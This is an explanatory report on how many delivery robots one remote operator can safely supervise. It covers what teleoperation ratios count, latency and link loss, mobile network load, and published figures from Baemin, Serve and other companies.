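# How many delivery robots can one remote operator safely supervise?

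## What is being counted when one operator supervises several robots?

A delivery robot is a small electric vehicle that carries food, groceries or parcels from a shop or local depot to the customer. It drives itself most of the time. When it meets something it cannot handle, a remote operator (a person who monitors, advises or drives the robot from another place) helps it over a mobile data link. One operator usually looks after several robots, and companies express this as a ratio, such as "one operator to ten robots". How many robots a person can safely supervise depends first on what is counted in that ratio.

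Starship Technologies says in *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* that its network, the largest, has more than 3,000 robots in eight countries. A Starship robot is a six-wheeled box about 70 cm long, 57 cm wide and 57 cm high that carries up to 10 kg, according to the specification sheet in Wevolver's *Starship Technologies*. Starship Technologies' *Who we are* gives an empty weight of about 38 kg and a speed of about 6.4 km/h, a brisk walking pace. The robot senses its surroundings with twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light.

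Other robots are heavier or faster. The third-generation robot from Serve Robotics, an American company with over 2,000 robots, has a top speed of 18 km/h, according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). A new model from Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, weighs a little under 100 kg and reaches 15 km/h (Ko, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*, 2026). The American platform DoorDash built its robot, Dot, for bike lanes and roads as well as pavements and driveways, according to The Robot Report. These differences matter for supervision because heavier or faster robots can do more harm. At top speed, the Baemin robot has roughly fourteen times the kinetic energy of an empty Starship robot, and it travels about four metres for every second an operator takes to understand the situation.

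For part of every trip, a delivery robot stands still outside the shop or at the customer's door. A Serve robot starts its day at a depot near its delivery area. When an order arrives from a delivery platform, the robot drives to the restaurant, waits outside and alerts the staff. Someone loads the food, and the robot drives to the address, where the customer comes to the kerb and unlocks the bin with an app or a code. At night the robot returns to the depot to charge. Baemin's customers choose a robot when they order and collect their goods on the ground floor of their building. The average delivery took about 25 minutes even in the July rains, according to 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*.

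### The remote modes and the field team

*Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a University of Haifa study based on interviews with people in the industry, describes three ways an operator can help from a distance. The least involved is remote monitoring, in which the operator watches the robots' video and status while they drive themselves. One interviewee described an overview screen that marks online robots in green. The operator looks for signs of trouble and does nothing else unless some appear. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a precondition for the other two modes, advising and steering, rather than as a separate form of remote operation, because an operator must first look at what the vehicle is sending.

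In tele-assistance, the operator gives a high-level instruction, which the robot carries out itself. For example, when a robot stops at a complicated T-junction, the operator checks the camera pictures and presses "go", and the robot drives on. Some systems let the operator click on a destination or draw the exact path on a map. One interviewee's company hoped to give each operator 10, 20 or even 100 simultaneous tasks by limiting operators to such decisions.

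Tele-driving means steering the robot directly in real time. If a fallen tree blocks the planned path and the robot has no permitted way around it, the operator can take over and drive past it with the arrow keys of a keyboard or a games controller. This occupies the operator with one robot until it can continue alone, so companies prefer tele-assistance when that is enough. Tele-driving also needs a more capable robot and network, because the operator must receive camera images with little delay.

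When remote help fails, a field team goes out to stand up a robot that has tipped over, or to charge or retrieve one with a flat battery. Field visits are expensive, and operators sometimes order them too soon. An executive at a remote-operation software company told the Haifa researchers that operators get frustrated with the troubleshooting steps (reset the camera, restart the onboard computer, check the battery) and hand the problem to a technician before finishing them.

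At Serve, the severity of an event determines who handles it. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) explains that when a robot detects that it cannot proceed, it flags its condition and a remote supervisor gives it corrective guidance. If the robot detects an impact, a supervisor reviews the event first and may pass it to an incident team, which decides whether someone must fetch the robot.

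From here on, an intervention is any occasion on which a remote operator instructs or drives a robot, whether with a single tap on "go" or ten minutes of tele-driving. But Shi and colleagues describe a classification that separates releasing a vehicle to start or continue its ride from both assistance and driving. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers of interventions for the same work. Even if they counted the same way, their totals would not show how long each intervention kept the operator busy.

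### Why robots need help

People are one of the main reasons robots need an operator's help. Pranksters put traffic cones in front of robots or buckets over their cameras, and some try to push them over or steal the delivery. Friendly crowds can also block a robot, as when children gather round it. The operator may have to speak to bystanders through the robot's loudspeaker, or help a customer when the lid will not open.

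Seven of the fifteen people in the Haifa study named communication as a primary obstacle. Mobile networks slow down when many devices share them, and tall buildings on narrow streets weaken both the data link and the satellite positioning signal. When a robot needs help because it has lost its connection, the operator cannot help it remotely.

Bins, parked vehicles, pushchairs and electric scooters can block a robot's path. The robot normally tries to plan another route and alerts the control room only when it finds none. Bad surfaces and weather can stop it even on an open path, for example when a wheel drops into a groove in the pavement, a slope is too steep for the motors, or snow hides the edge of the lane.

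Crossings are difficult for several reasons. Many robots stop at points the company has marked in advance and wait for permission to proceed. Drivers cannot make eye contact with a robot, and one interviewee described the driver and the robot each hesitating and then setting off at the same moment. Rules add work, since some places bar robots from certain neighbourhoods or require a human escort, and some laws require a human operator to handle the crossing. Batteries, sensors, cameras and lids also break down, which is mostly a nuisance on a pavement but can stop traffic in the middle of a crossing.

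A jammed lid affects only one robot, but snow, an overloaded network or a busy crossing can affect several at once. *Interviewing stakeholders on the teleoperation of last-mile delivery robots*, an earlier report by Grimberg, Boker and Lanir from the same interviews, describes an interviewee who had seen five robots standing at a crossing without going over and guessed that they were waiting for operators. This is only a bystander's guess, but it illustrates a weakness of any average, since an operator with five usually quiet robots may get five requests in the same minute.

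### Four meanings of the teleoperation ratio

"One operator to ten robots" could mean that the operator watches ten robots, that ten robots can request the operator's help, that ten are moving at once, or that the company owns ten robots for every operator on shift. The operator's work differs in each case, and the four counts can differ widely within one fleet, as a small hypothetical fleet shows.

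Suppose a company owns 60 robots and has four operators on shift. At 6 p.m., 20 of the robots are in the depot, charging or awaiting repair, and 40 are on the streets. Of those, 24 are driving and 16 are standing outside shops or waiting for customers. Each operator's screen shows live video from four robots.

| Which robots count | Number of robots | Teleoperation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Watched: an operator has their live video on screen | 16 | one operator to 4 robots |
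| Moving at that moment | 24 | one operator to 6 robots |
| On call: out in service and able to request help | 40 | one operator to 10 robots |
| Owned: the whole fleet, including the depot | 60 | one operator to 15 robots |

The company could truthfully advertise any of these figures. They all describe the same operators' work on the same evening, yet the highest is nearly four times the lowest.

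The ratio also depends on which people are counted. In some control rooms, an observer watches the robots but cannot act, an operator intervenes, and a shift manager oversees both. In others, one person does everything. If two of the four people in the example only watched and the other two only intervened, the company could claim one observer or one intervening operator per 20 robots, even though it still employed all four people.

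From here on, "teleoperation ratio" means robots on call per operator on duty. It covers every robot out in service and every person on shift who monitors, assists or drives. The example fleet therefore has ten robots per operator. The ratio excludes robots in the depot because they need nothing from remote operators. It includes stationary robots on the street because a robot waiting outside a restaurant can still need help with a jammed lid or a crowd around it.

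Published figures often use the whole-fleet reading, which divides all the vehicles in a fleet by the number of operators on duty. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control*. Futurism reported this as one agent to roughly 41 vehicles, though the division gives about 43. If any cars were parked or charging, each agent had fewer active cars than this ratio suggests. Waymo's agents respond to requests from the vehicles, so the ratio also does not mean that each agent was watching 43 cars.

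A delivery robot fleet can be much larger than the number of robots at work. *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, a newsletter post (Jaimin, 2026), quotes a Serve figure of 812 robots out delivering on an average day. With a fleet of about 2,000, the ratio of robots to operators would be about two and a half times as high if it counted the whole fleet instead of only the active robots.

What a ratio counts can change even within one company. Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin, says that one person can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025 (Lee, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, 2026). Over the same period, the company stopped requiring operators to watch every robot continuously and began assigning them tasks only when a robot needed help. The early figure therefore seems to be a count of robots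 being watched and the later one a count of robots on call, which probably explains some of the seven- to tenfold rise. Some of the rise also reflects less work for operators, since the company reports that interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level. The whole fleet has only a little over 20 robots, so the company is in effect claiming that one person can cover all of it.

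### Why companies want a higher ratio, and why safety may pull the other way

The commercial motive is wages. Serve Robotics calls labour the largest cost of delivery and tells investors that its robots are cheaper to run than remotely operated ones because a single supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. The operator's cost per delivery is

$$c = \frac{w}{N \cdot d}$$

where $w$ is the hourly cost of an operator, $N$ the number of robots on call per operator and $d$ the number of deliveries each robot makes per hour. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an operator costs $24 an hour and each robot makes one delivery an hour. With one robot per operator, supervision adds $24 to every delivery, which is hopeless for a takeaway meal. With three robots it adds $8, with ten $2.40 and with twenty $1.20.

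Most of the saving comes from the first few robots added per operator. Going from one robot to three saves $16 per delivery, while going from ten to twenty saves $1.20, which still matters in a business with thin margins and many deliveries. The formula leaves out loading, maintenance and field visits, which a higher ratio does not reduce. Executives of Coco Robotics, another delivery robot company, want interventions to become rare enough for one operator to oversee ten or more robots safely, as part of a tenfold cut in the cost of delivery, according to the interview summary in Sacra's *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*. The summary includes no measure of safety.

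One reason for caution is that an operator with more robots has less time to look at each one, and may turn to a robot in difficulty without knowing what happened in the previous minute. One of the Haifa interviewees said that gaining control of a device does not mean understanding the situation. A second robot may also have to wait while the operator deals with the first, which is more dangerous if the waiting robot has stopped in a road.

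Serve, which has an obvious commercial interest, argues the opposite. It says robots that rely primarily on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. Its robots brake automatically, even when a supervisor's command would put them at risk of a collision. If such onboard systems work well, a robot that needs less human attention could be safer than one under constant watch, and each operator could supervise more robots with no loss of safety.

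That argument holds only if the ratio rises because the robots need less help. A company can also go from five robots per operator to ten by halving its number of operators, even if each robot needs as much help as before. The published ratio would be the same in both cases.

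## How does an operator control a robot that is out of sight?

A remote operator, often in a different city from the robot, controls it over a data link using camera pictures and a map. Controlling a robot that is out of sight is usually called non-line-of-sight teleoperation. Pictures and commands both arrive slightly late, so the robot has to operate safely on its own for at least a fraction of a second at a time, and for much longer if the link fails.

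### One intervention, step by step

Suppose a robot driving along a pavement comes to a row of barriers around a hole. Its software finds no permitted way past, so the robot stops and sends a request to the control room with its position and the reason for stopping. The video that follows contains far more data than the request, so the robot's computer compresses it and sends it in small packets to the nearest mobile mast. A computer in the control room decompresses and displays it. The operators described in *Navigating the Last Mile* typically get front, rear and side views at 20 to 30 frames per second.

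The operator now has to work out what is wrong, which can take far longer than the data takes to travel. In this case the operator sees enough room between the barriers and the kerb, and clicks a few points on the map. Software joins the points into a path and sends it to the robot. The robot compares the path with what its sensors detect, chooses a speed and drives on.

Shi and colleagues distinguish tele-assistance from tele-driving by what the robot does with the operator's input. In tele-assistance, the input goes to the software that interprets the scene or plans the route, and the robot can still change or reject the plan. In tele-driving, the input goes to the controls that turn the wheels. The distinction does not depend on which device the operator uses, so turning a steering wheel counts as assistance if the robot uses the movement only as a hint about which side of an object to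 pass.

Even in tele-driving, onboard software can limit the damage from a bad command by blocking a turn that would cause a collision or by capping the speed near objects. In tele-assistance, however, when an operator marks something in the vehicle's path as harmless, such as a shadow detected as an obstacle, the vehicle may enter an area that its software would otherwise have avoided. Shi and colleagues warn that its collision avoidance may then be unreliable, so the operator must keep watching until the vehicle is through.

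### Where the delay comes from

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and the robot's response. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both delays on a car in Luxembourg. To measure the command delay, they attached one motion sensor to the steering wheel in the control room and another to the steering wheel in the car. To measure the video delay, they set a light in front of the car's camera to come on when the car's steering wheel began to turn, and a sensor on the operator's screen detected when the light appeared.

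Over a commercial 5G network, the median delay was 190 milliseconds (ms) for video, 311 ms for commands and 498 ms in total. Over 4G, the total was 516 ms, which is 18 ms longer. The average 5G delay breaks down as follows.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image and passes it to the car's computer | about 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares the video for sending | 39 ms |
| Video crosses the network | 15 ms |
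| Control-room software processes the video | 10.5 ms |
| Screen shows the next frame | 8 ms |
| Operator notices, decides and acts | not included |
| Computers at both ends process the command | about 25 ms |
| Command crosses the network | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | about 270 ms |

The researchers could not directly measure the delays from the camera and the steering, so they estimated both by subtracting everything else from the total. Even so, the network accounts for only about 25 ms of the half-second total. A company that wants a faster response may gain more from a better camera than from a better mobile contract.

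Much of the delay measured on smaller machines also came from outside the mobile network. In *MABEL* (2026), video from a wheeled robot with two arms took 137 ms to reach the screen over the robot's own hotspot and 150 ms over a local network. Delays were much longer for a remotely controlled wheelchair in *AVD* (2026). By rough observation, its video lagged by 400 to 600 ms and its commands took another 200 to 350 ms over a local wireless link.

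A small robot's motors may respond faster than a car's steering. Without the 270 ms for steering, the Luxembourg chain takes about 230 ms, so 300 ms is a plausible total for a well-built delivery robot on a good connection.

The Luxembourg car was standing in a car park, but a moving vehicle switches between masts and passes in and out of good reception. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes several months of driving loops of four to six kilometres through Minneapolis while sending camera data over 5G. The target was to have each frame ready to display within 100 ms. With lightly compressed video from one camera, 29% of frames missed that target, compared with about 0.5% under stronger compression.

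The remaining half a per cent matters because late frames tend to come together. During a handover from one mast to the next, the average network delay of a frame rose from 48 to 89 ms. In one run with three cameras, the available capacity collapsed and the delay climbed from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds. Such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. The delay builds up because frames queue on the vehicle until the network has carried the ones ahead of them. The operator may then see a clear, moving picture of the street as it was four seconds ago.

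Commands arrived much faster, with a median delay of 17 ms, because they are small and travel in the direction that mobile networks serve best. A delivery robot switches masts less often than a car, but it can spend longer in a place with poor reception.

Variation in latency also makes remote control harder. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which remote control worked better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. An operator can learn to steer a little early if the delay is always 200 ms, but not if it jumps between 100 ms and a second.

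### How far the robot travels before it responds

The distance a robot covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the length of the delay. The table shows this distance for a delay of 300 ms, first alone and then with one second added for the operator to notice a hazard and react. One second is an optimistic assumption, because it requires the operator to be looking at the right robot already.

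| Speed | Distance in 300 ms | Distance in 300 ms plus a one-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h (walking pace) | 0.5 m | 2.2 m |
| 15 km/h | 1.25 m | 5.4 m |
| 21 km/h | 1.75 m | 7.6 m |

Braking distance adds to these figures. If a child steps out three metres ahead of a robot travelling at 15 km/h, the robot will reach the child before the operator's brake command arrives. At walking pace, an operator with a good link and undivided attention might just stop the robot in time. Someone supervising several robots can't count on having either, so emergency braking has to happen on board, and the operator should handle problems that can wait a few seconds.

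### Why delay harms tele-driving more than tele-assistance

An operator steers by constantly making small corrections. If the robot drifts left, the operator steers right, but the video shows where the robot was a moment ago. By the time it shows the robot back on course, the robot has already gone too far right. The operator then corrects the other way, again too late, and the robot begins to weave.

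In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) reproduced this effect in 180 simulated drives at 30 km/h. With 150 ms of video delay, the car completed every route. With 225 ms, it completed fewer than half. Delaying the commands as well worsened the results. The exact thresholds do not carry over to delivery robots, because an automatic controller steered the car, whereas a person might slow down or learn to anticipate, and a robot at walking pace covers only a fifth of the distance in the same time. But control of a delivery robot can probably also break down suddenly. The 75 ms difference in these tests is a small change for a mobile network.

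Driving slowly is the simplest way to cope with video delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average delay of 202 ms, with peaks above 300 ms, and judges this good enough for safe remote driving below 20 km/h. Most pavement robots travel below that speed, though the limit is an engineering judgement rather than a finding about accidents. An operator can also drive in short bursts, stopping after each one until the video catches up. This is safer, but it keeps the operator busy with one robot for longer.

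In tele-assistance, the robot makes its own steering corrections, so they don't depend on the mobile link. If an instruction to pass a barrier on the left arrives half a second late, the robot just sets off half a second later.

An operator's permission to cross a road can go out of date. With half a second of latency and one second of human reaction time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres between the moment the camera records a clear road and the moment the robot moves. The robot should therefore check the road again before it sets off, and discard any command that is too old. To measure a command's age, the clocks at both ends must agree. Shi and colleagues list clock synchronisation as a possible function of a vehicle's onboard safety unit.

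A predictive display can make steering easier. A computer uses the latest picture, the robot's speed and the commands already on their way to estimate where the robot is now, and draws it there on the screen. The operator steers the drawn robot instead of reacting to the delayed picture. This works best around fixed objects such as barriers, because the display can't show that a pedestrian has just changed direction. The estimated position will also be wrong if a wheel slips.

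### What the operator cannot see, hear or feel

Even without a delay, the video would leave out much of what a person on the spot would notice. An ordinary camera image is flat, so the operator must judge depth from clues such as the size of familiar objects. That makes it hard to tell whether a gap is wide enough or how fast a car is approaching. The operator also can't see past the edge of the frame, so a cyclist coming from the side may appear without warning. Because a small robot's camera sits low, a bin or a parked car can hide most of the street.

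Remote operators also lose most sound and touch. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* said that driving from a screen takes much more concentration because hearing and bodily sensations are missing. Remote operators can hardly feel a robot's motion, forces or vibration, according to *Human–Machine Telecollaboration Accelerates the Safe Deployment of Large-Scale Autonomous Robots* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an opinion article about a framework used on more than 200 of Alibaba's delivery robots. Someone walking beside the robot would hear a wheel spinning or see the body start to tip. The operator may notice only that the picture has stopped moving forward, which could also mean that the video has frozen.

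Engineers can replace some of this information. A microphone picks up traffic and voices, and a tilt sensor can trigger a warning on the screen. Side and rear cameras widen the view, while a map or 3D laser scan shows where the robot is relative to its surroundings. But in *Still Not Solved*, a review of research on remote-control interfaces, Rea and Seo (2022) point out that more sensors do not always improve an operator's understanding, because people can attend to only so much at once.

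More cameras also put more load on the link. When Fezeu and colleagues sent merged video from three cameras instead of one, 13% of frames missed the 100 ms target with one streaming method and about 4% with another. The benefit of each extra view therefore has to outweigh any delay it adds to the others.

Remote drivers make mistakes even with a car's full set of controls. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. The count does not show how often such errors happen per kilometre, and cars in city traffic are harder to drive than pavement robots. The remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience, so practice appears to make up for some of what they lose by not being in the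 car.

### When the link degrades or drops

A mobile link often gets worse before it fails. Streaming software can respond by sending fewer or less detailed frames, but it may react too slowly. In one Minneapolis run, a widely used video-call system took about ten seconds to react to a sudden fall in capacity, while frames piled up in the queue. One safeguard is to stamp each frame with its capture time. If the picture is old, software can then warn the operator and slow the robot down.

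A second SIM card from a different mobile network lets the robot switch when the first network deteriorates. In a trial by Fezeu and colleagues, switching kept video delay below 100 ms most of the time. The switch may interrupt the connection, however. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an interruption of about two seconds may be acceptable for wheeled robots, but not for walking robots on difficult ground, which have to keep their balance. At 15 km/h, a wheeled robot travels more than eight metres in two seconds, so it must be able to drive itself or stop during the interruption.

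The robot can avoid the gap by sending every packet over both networks at once. If one copy is lost or late, the other may still arrive in time, but this doubles the amount of data sent. *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared strategies by replaying recordings of two 5G networks made from a moving vehicle. On rural roads, sending duplicates only when the connection showed signs of trouble worked almost as well as duplicating everything, with much less extra data. Simply switching between networks helped little there, unlike in the Minneapolis trial.

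The benefit of a second network depends on whether the two fail at different times. If each is unusable 1% of the time and their faults are unrelated, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. If they always fail together, the second network adds nothing. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues found that problems on the two rural networks they studied partly coincided, so the benefit there falls between these two cases.

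When every connection fails, a robot that was driving itself can carry on for a while, since it does not need the link to steer. A robot under tele-driving has lost its driver and usually makes a safe stop, which is its automatic halt when it loses its link or cannot continue. This is reasonable on a wide pavement, where the robot may be in the way but people can walk round it.

A robot that stops when it loses its connection can be left in the path of traffic if it is crossing a road. At walking pace, it needs about four seconds to cross a seven-metre road. If the connection drops after two seconds, the robot stops in the middle, low enough for a driver to overlook. The operator cannot move it until the connection returns, and a field team may be many minutes away. If a whole network fails, this can happen to many robots at once.

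The same problem affects larger vehicles. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier simulation by several members of their group, in which a remotely driven car lost its link on a city street and braked in a straight line. They concluded that this response could be unsafe, given their assumptions about how the drivers behind would react. They argue that a vehicle that stops without examining its surroundings has not minimised the risk, even if the stop ends safely.

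A robot that loses its connection while crossing a road could instead continue to the far kerb or go back, but either move is safe only if it can detect approaching traffic by itself. But companies call in operators where they do not fully trust the robot's judgement. Since no one can guarantee the connection, Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can bring itself to an acceptable stop with a dedicated onboard system. For a delivery robot, this would mean not leaving the kerb unless it could clear the road without help. A good signal at the kerb is useful, but it does not guarantee that the connection will last until the robot reaches the other side.

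### Sending video from many robots at once

Mobile networks give more capacity to downloads than to uploads, because most customers watch video rather than send it. Delivery robots send video to their operators, so they need more capacity for uploads than for downloads. On the three networks in Minneapolis, average download speeds ranged from 263 to 570 megabits per second (Mbps), and average upload speeds from 47 to 78 Mbps.

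The compressed video in the Luxembourg test used about 1.4 Mbps. At that rate, ten robots sending four camera views each would need about 55 Mbps. Fezeu and colleagues allowed 8 Mbps for each camera, which would bring the total to 320 Mbps. Robots spread across a city connect through many masts, so one mast rarely has to carry all this traffic. They are more likely to share a mast when they gather outside a popular restaurant or at a blocked junction. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* gave the example of several robots held up by the same puddle. If their operators all open too many cameras, the video stutters and none of the operators can work.

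Fezeu and colleagues tested how two vehicles compete for radio capacity when both send laser-scanner data. Each got about half the capacity that one vehicle had alone, and the median delay more than doubled. Laser data is far bulkier than a delivery robot's video, so it would take more than two robots to cause the same slowdown.

The control room can reduce the network load by requesting less video. The wheelchair in *AVD* prioritizes some camera streams because four full-resolution streams at once saturated its wireless link. The control room for a fleet can similarly show a small, infrequently updated preview from each robot and full video only from the one that needs help. The largest compressed frames in the Luxembourg test were about 50 kilobits. Ten robots that each sent one such frame per second would use about 0.5 Mbps, compared with about 14 Mbps for ten continuous single-camera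 streams.

Sending fewer frames reduces the load but makes monitoring less reliable. At one frame per second, a robot moving at walking pace travels 1.7 metres between frames, and a brief contact with a pedestrian could happen entirely between two of them. Some fleets could send no video until a robot requests help, which would cut the load almost to nothing. The robot could store the last ten seconds of video and send them with its request to show what led up to it, but it would have to wait while the operator watched them.

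## How many robots does one operator supervise today?

Reported ratios range from one robot per operator to more than 20. The highest figure comes from one company and describes a small grocery service in Seoul. The only figure for Starship, which has the largest fleet, is an estimate by someone who referred to Starship as another company. Serve has explained how its supervisors help robots, but not how many robots each supervisor covers.

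### Estimates from people in the industry

The University of Haifa study *Navigating the Last Mile* is the broadest source on ordinary practice. The researchers interviewed 15 people from five countries who worked in delivery or remote operation. The interviews were mostly online and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers found participants through existing contacts, LinkedIn and emails to companies, and chose them to cover a variety of roles. Many worked at start-ups that had raised one or two main rounds of investment. Two researchers agreed on a list of themes, tested it by coding some interviews independently and comparing the results, and then divided up the remaining transcripts.

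Interviews are better for finding out what goes wrong on the street than for establishing a typical ratio, because a problem is worth knowing about even if only one person mentions it. Five interviewees described one person monitoring several robots, but only one, P13, estimated a ratio for the market as a whole. P13 thought that one operator to three robots was usual and that more advanced companies, such as Starship, had reached about one to seven. Both figures are rough estimates, and P13 qualified each with "something like that". The researchers concluded that the ratio is not well established.

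It is also unclear which robots P13 was counting. Elsewhere in the interview, P13 described a control centre where one person handles seven robots by responding to whichever has just sent an alert. If P13 meant the same arrangement at Starship, the seven are the robots whose alerts one operator answers. The study does not connect the two remarks.

Another interviewee, P14, said their company had until recently assigned one operator to each robot. The operators worked from different parts of the United States to cover the time zones, and they used Xbox controllers. The use of these controllers suggests a lot of tele-driving, which limits an operator to one robot at a time.

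The study was submitted in May 2025, so these figures all describe the industry before then. In early 2025, each of Baemin's operators in Seoul was watching two or three robots, which gives some support to the estimate of three.

### Baemin's rise from three robots to twenty

Baemin's robots deliver groceries from one store in Nonhyeon-dong, a busy part of Seoul's Gangnam district. Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin, published results from the service on 2 December 2026. The table combines figures from Lee and a Korean newspaper report, *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026).

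| | At launch, February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the fleet | 4 | a little over 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | 2.5 km |
| Autonomous distance per month | 56 km | over 7,000 km |
| Share of distance without intervention | not given | 99.2% |
| Interventions per delivery | starting level | about one-eighth of that |
| Robots per operator | 2 or 3 | more than 20 |

변 gives an intermediate figure of ten or more robots per operator by April 2026. The ratio therefore roughly doubled in the following eight months.

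The company credits its switch from constant watching to assigned tasks. It also uses data from daily deliveries to update the robots' maps with roadworks and other changes. 변 puts more weight on the robots' growing ability to drive themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but they affect safety differently. Better driving reduces the number of problems, but without constant watching, an operator may never see a problem that the robot fails to report.

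The early ratio of two or three robots per operator probably reflected caution about a new service more than the limit of what an operator could do. An operator with 20 robots has seven to ten times as many to supervise, and cutting interventions to an eighth would roughly offset that if each robot made as many deliveries as before. But Baemin's robots have become far busier. At launch, four robots covered 56 km in a month, or 14 km each, which takes little more than two hours at a walking pace of 6 km/h. Each robot now covers about 350 km a month.

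The later ratio does not show that limit either, because one operator now covers the entire fleet and the ratio cannot rise until the company adds robots. The figures also can't show how the arrangement would work with 100 robots and five operators.

Supervising the robots is much less work than "one operator to more than 20 robots" suggests, because most of the 20 are standing still at any given moment. Driving 7,000 km at walking pace takes about 1,170 hours. The service runs 14 hours a day, or 420 hours in a 30-day month, so on average just under three robots are moving at once, and fewer if they drive faster. That is about as many robots as each operator had to watch at launch. The number must be higher when demand peaks, perhaps much higher, and a robot waiting at a customer's door can still need help.

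The ratio also leaves out shifts. Keeping one operator on duty for 14 hours a day, seven days a week, takes 98 hours of work a week, or about two and a half full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Counting everyone on the payroll, the ratio is closer to one employee for every eight robots.

Neither Lee nor 변 reports safety results for the different ratios. The company could have compared collisions, near misses or the time robots waited for help when each operator had three, ten and 20 robots. The published results are mainly about service. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17% while the time from dispatch to collection fell by 17%. In an internal survey, 93% of about 1,400 customers said they were satisfied, but customers wouldn't know whether a robot had forced someone off the pavement on its way to them.

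Kim Byung-oh, head of the company's robotics laboratory, made the closest thing to a safety statement in an interview with 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. Kim said the older robots had a partial blind spot directly behind them, which had caused no major problem because they mostly drive forwards, but gave no count of incidents. The new model has a rear camera.

The robots also became faster while the ratio was rising. 전 explains that Korean rules limited the older model to 10 km/h because it weighed more than 100 kg. The lighter new model may travel at 15 km/h, and its kinetic energy at top speed is about twice the old model's. If the accident rate did change, it would be hard to tell whether the ratio, the speed, the new sensors or the larger delivery area caused it.

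### What 99.2% of the distance leaves out

If Baemin's robots need help over 0.8% of the roughly 7,000 km they drive a month, operators are involved for about 56 km. Driving that distance at 6 km/h takes a little over nine hours a month, or about 19 minutes a day.

Nine hours is about 2% of the 420 hours the service runs each month. If this were the only work, one operator could in principle serve around 900 robots. Woowa Brothers does not claim this, and the figure is absurdly high because distance is a poor measure of an operator's workload.

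The main problem is that a stationary robot adds no distance, however long it occupies the operator. Suppose each robot stops once per kilometre and the operator takes 30 seconds to look at the cameras and press "go". Over 7,000 km a month, this adds up to 58 hours, six times as long as the tele-driving. If the robot then drives on by itself, the company could still report 99.2%. Dealing with a jammed lid, talking to a bystander and working out what has happened before the robot moves also take operator time without adding distance.

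Tele-driving itself may also take longer than nine hours, because operators are most likely to drive in awkward places, where they have to go slowly. At 2 km/h, the same 56 km would take 28 hours.

The percentage is more useful for checking claims about tele-driving. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, claims without evidence that remote staff steer the Seoul robots through every crossing. The remaining 0.8% is eight metres per kilometre, roughly the width of one two-lane road. If operators drove every crossing, the robots could cross only one narrow road per kilometre, with no other tele-driving, which is hard to believe in the middle of Seoul. The robots more likely make most crossings by themselves, perhaps after an operator has given permission.

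The fall in interventions per delivery is a better guide to the operator's work, but the company gives only the relative change, not the actual rate. Suppose that 20 robots each make one delivery an hour. If interventions fell from eight per delivery to one, the operator now gets 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes. If they fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the operator gets two an hour. An operator with 20 requests an hour would be busy for much of the shift, while one with two might struggle to stay alert.

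The share of distance the robots drove autonomously also changed little in the months before the announcement. 전 quotes Kim in August 2026 as saying that the robots already drove about 99% of the way themselves, and that the team was still fighting to reduce the last 1%. An increase from 99% to 99.2% would cut the assisted distance by a fifth, but Kim's figure was rounded, so the real change could have been larger or smaller.

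### What Serve, Starship, Coco and Kiwibot disclose

Serve Robotics (2026) reports that it had deployed 2,000 robots across 20 cities by the end of 2025. Its website says that the robots do most of the driving themselves and that trained staff can help remotely if safety requires it. Its annual report is slightly more specific and describes one supervisor overseeing "several" deliveries at once, which could mean three or 20.

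Outsiders cannot calculate the ratio from intervention counts either. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that no public figure exists for how often Serve's robots need remote assistance during deliveries. It adds that every request has a cost, so frequent help at crossings, crowded patios or blocked ramps would reduce the savings from automation.

In December 2026, Serve announced new navigation software called the Shared-Space Foundation Model. Rojas says it replaces hand-written navigation rules with a single learned system that uses cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. During the early rollout, supervisors intervened a third less often overall, and robots moved more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places.

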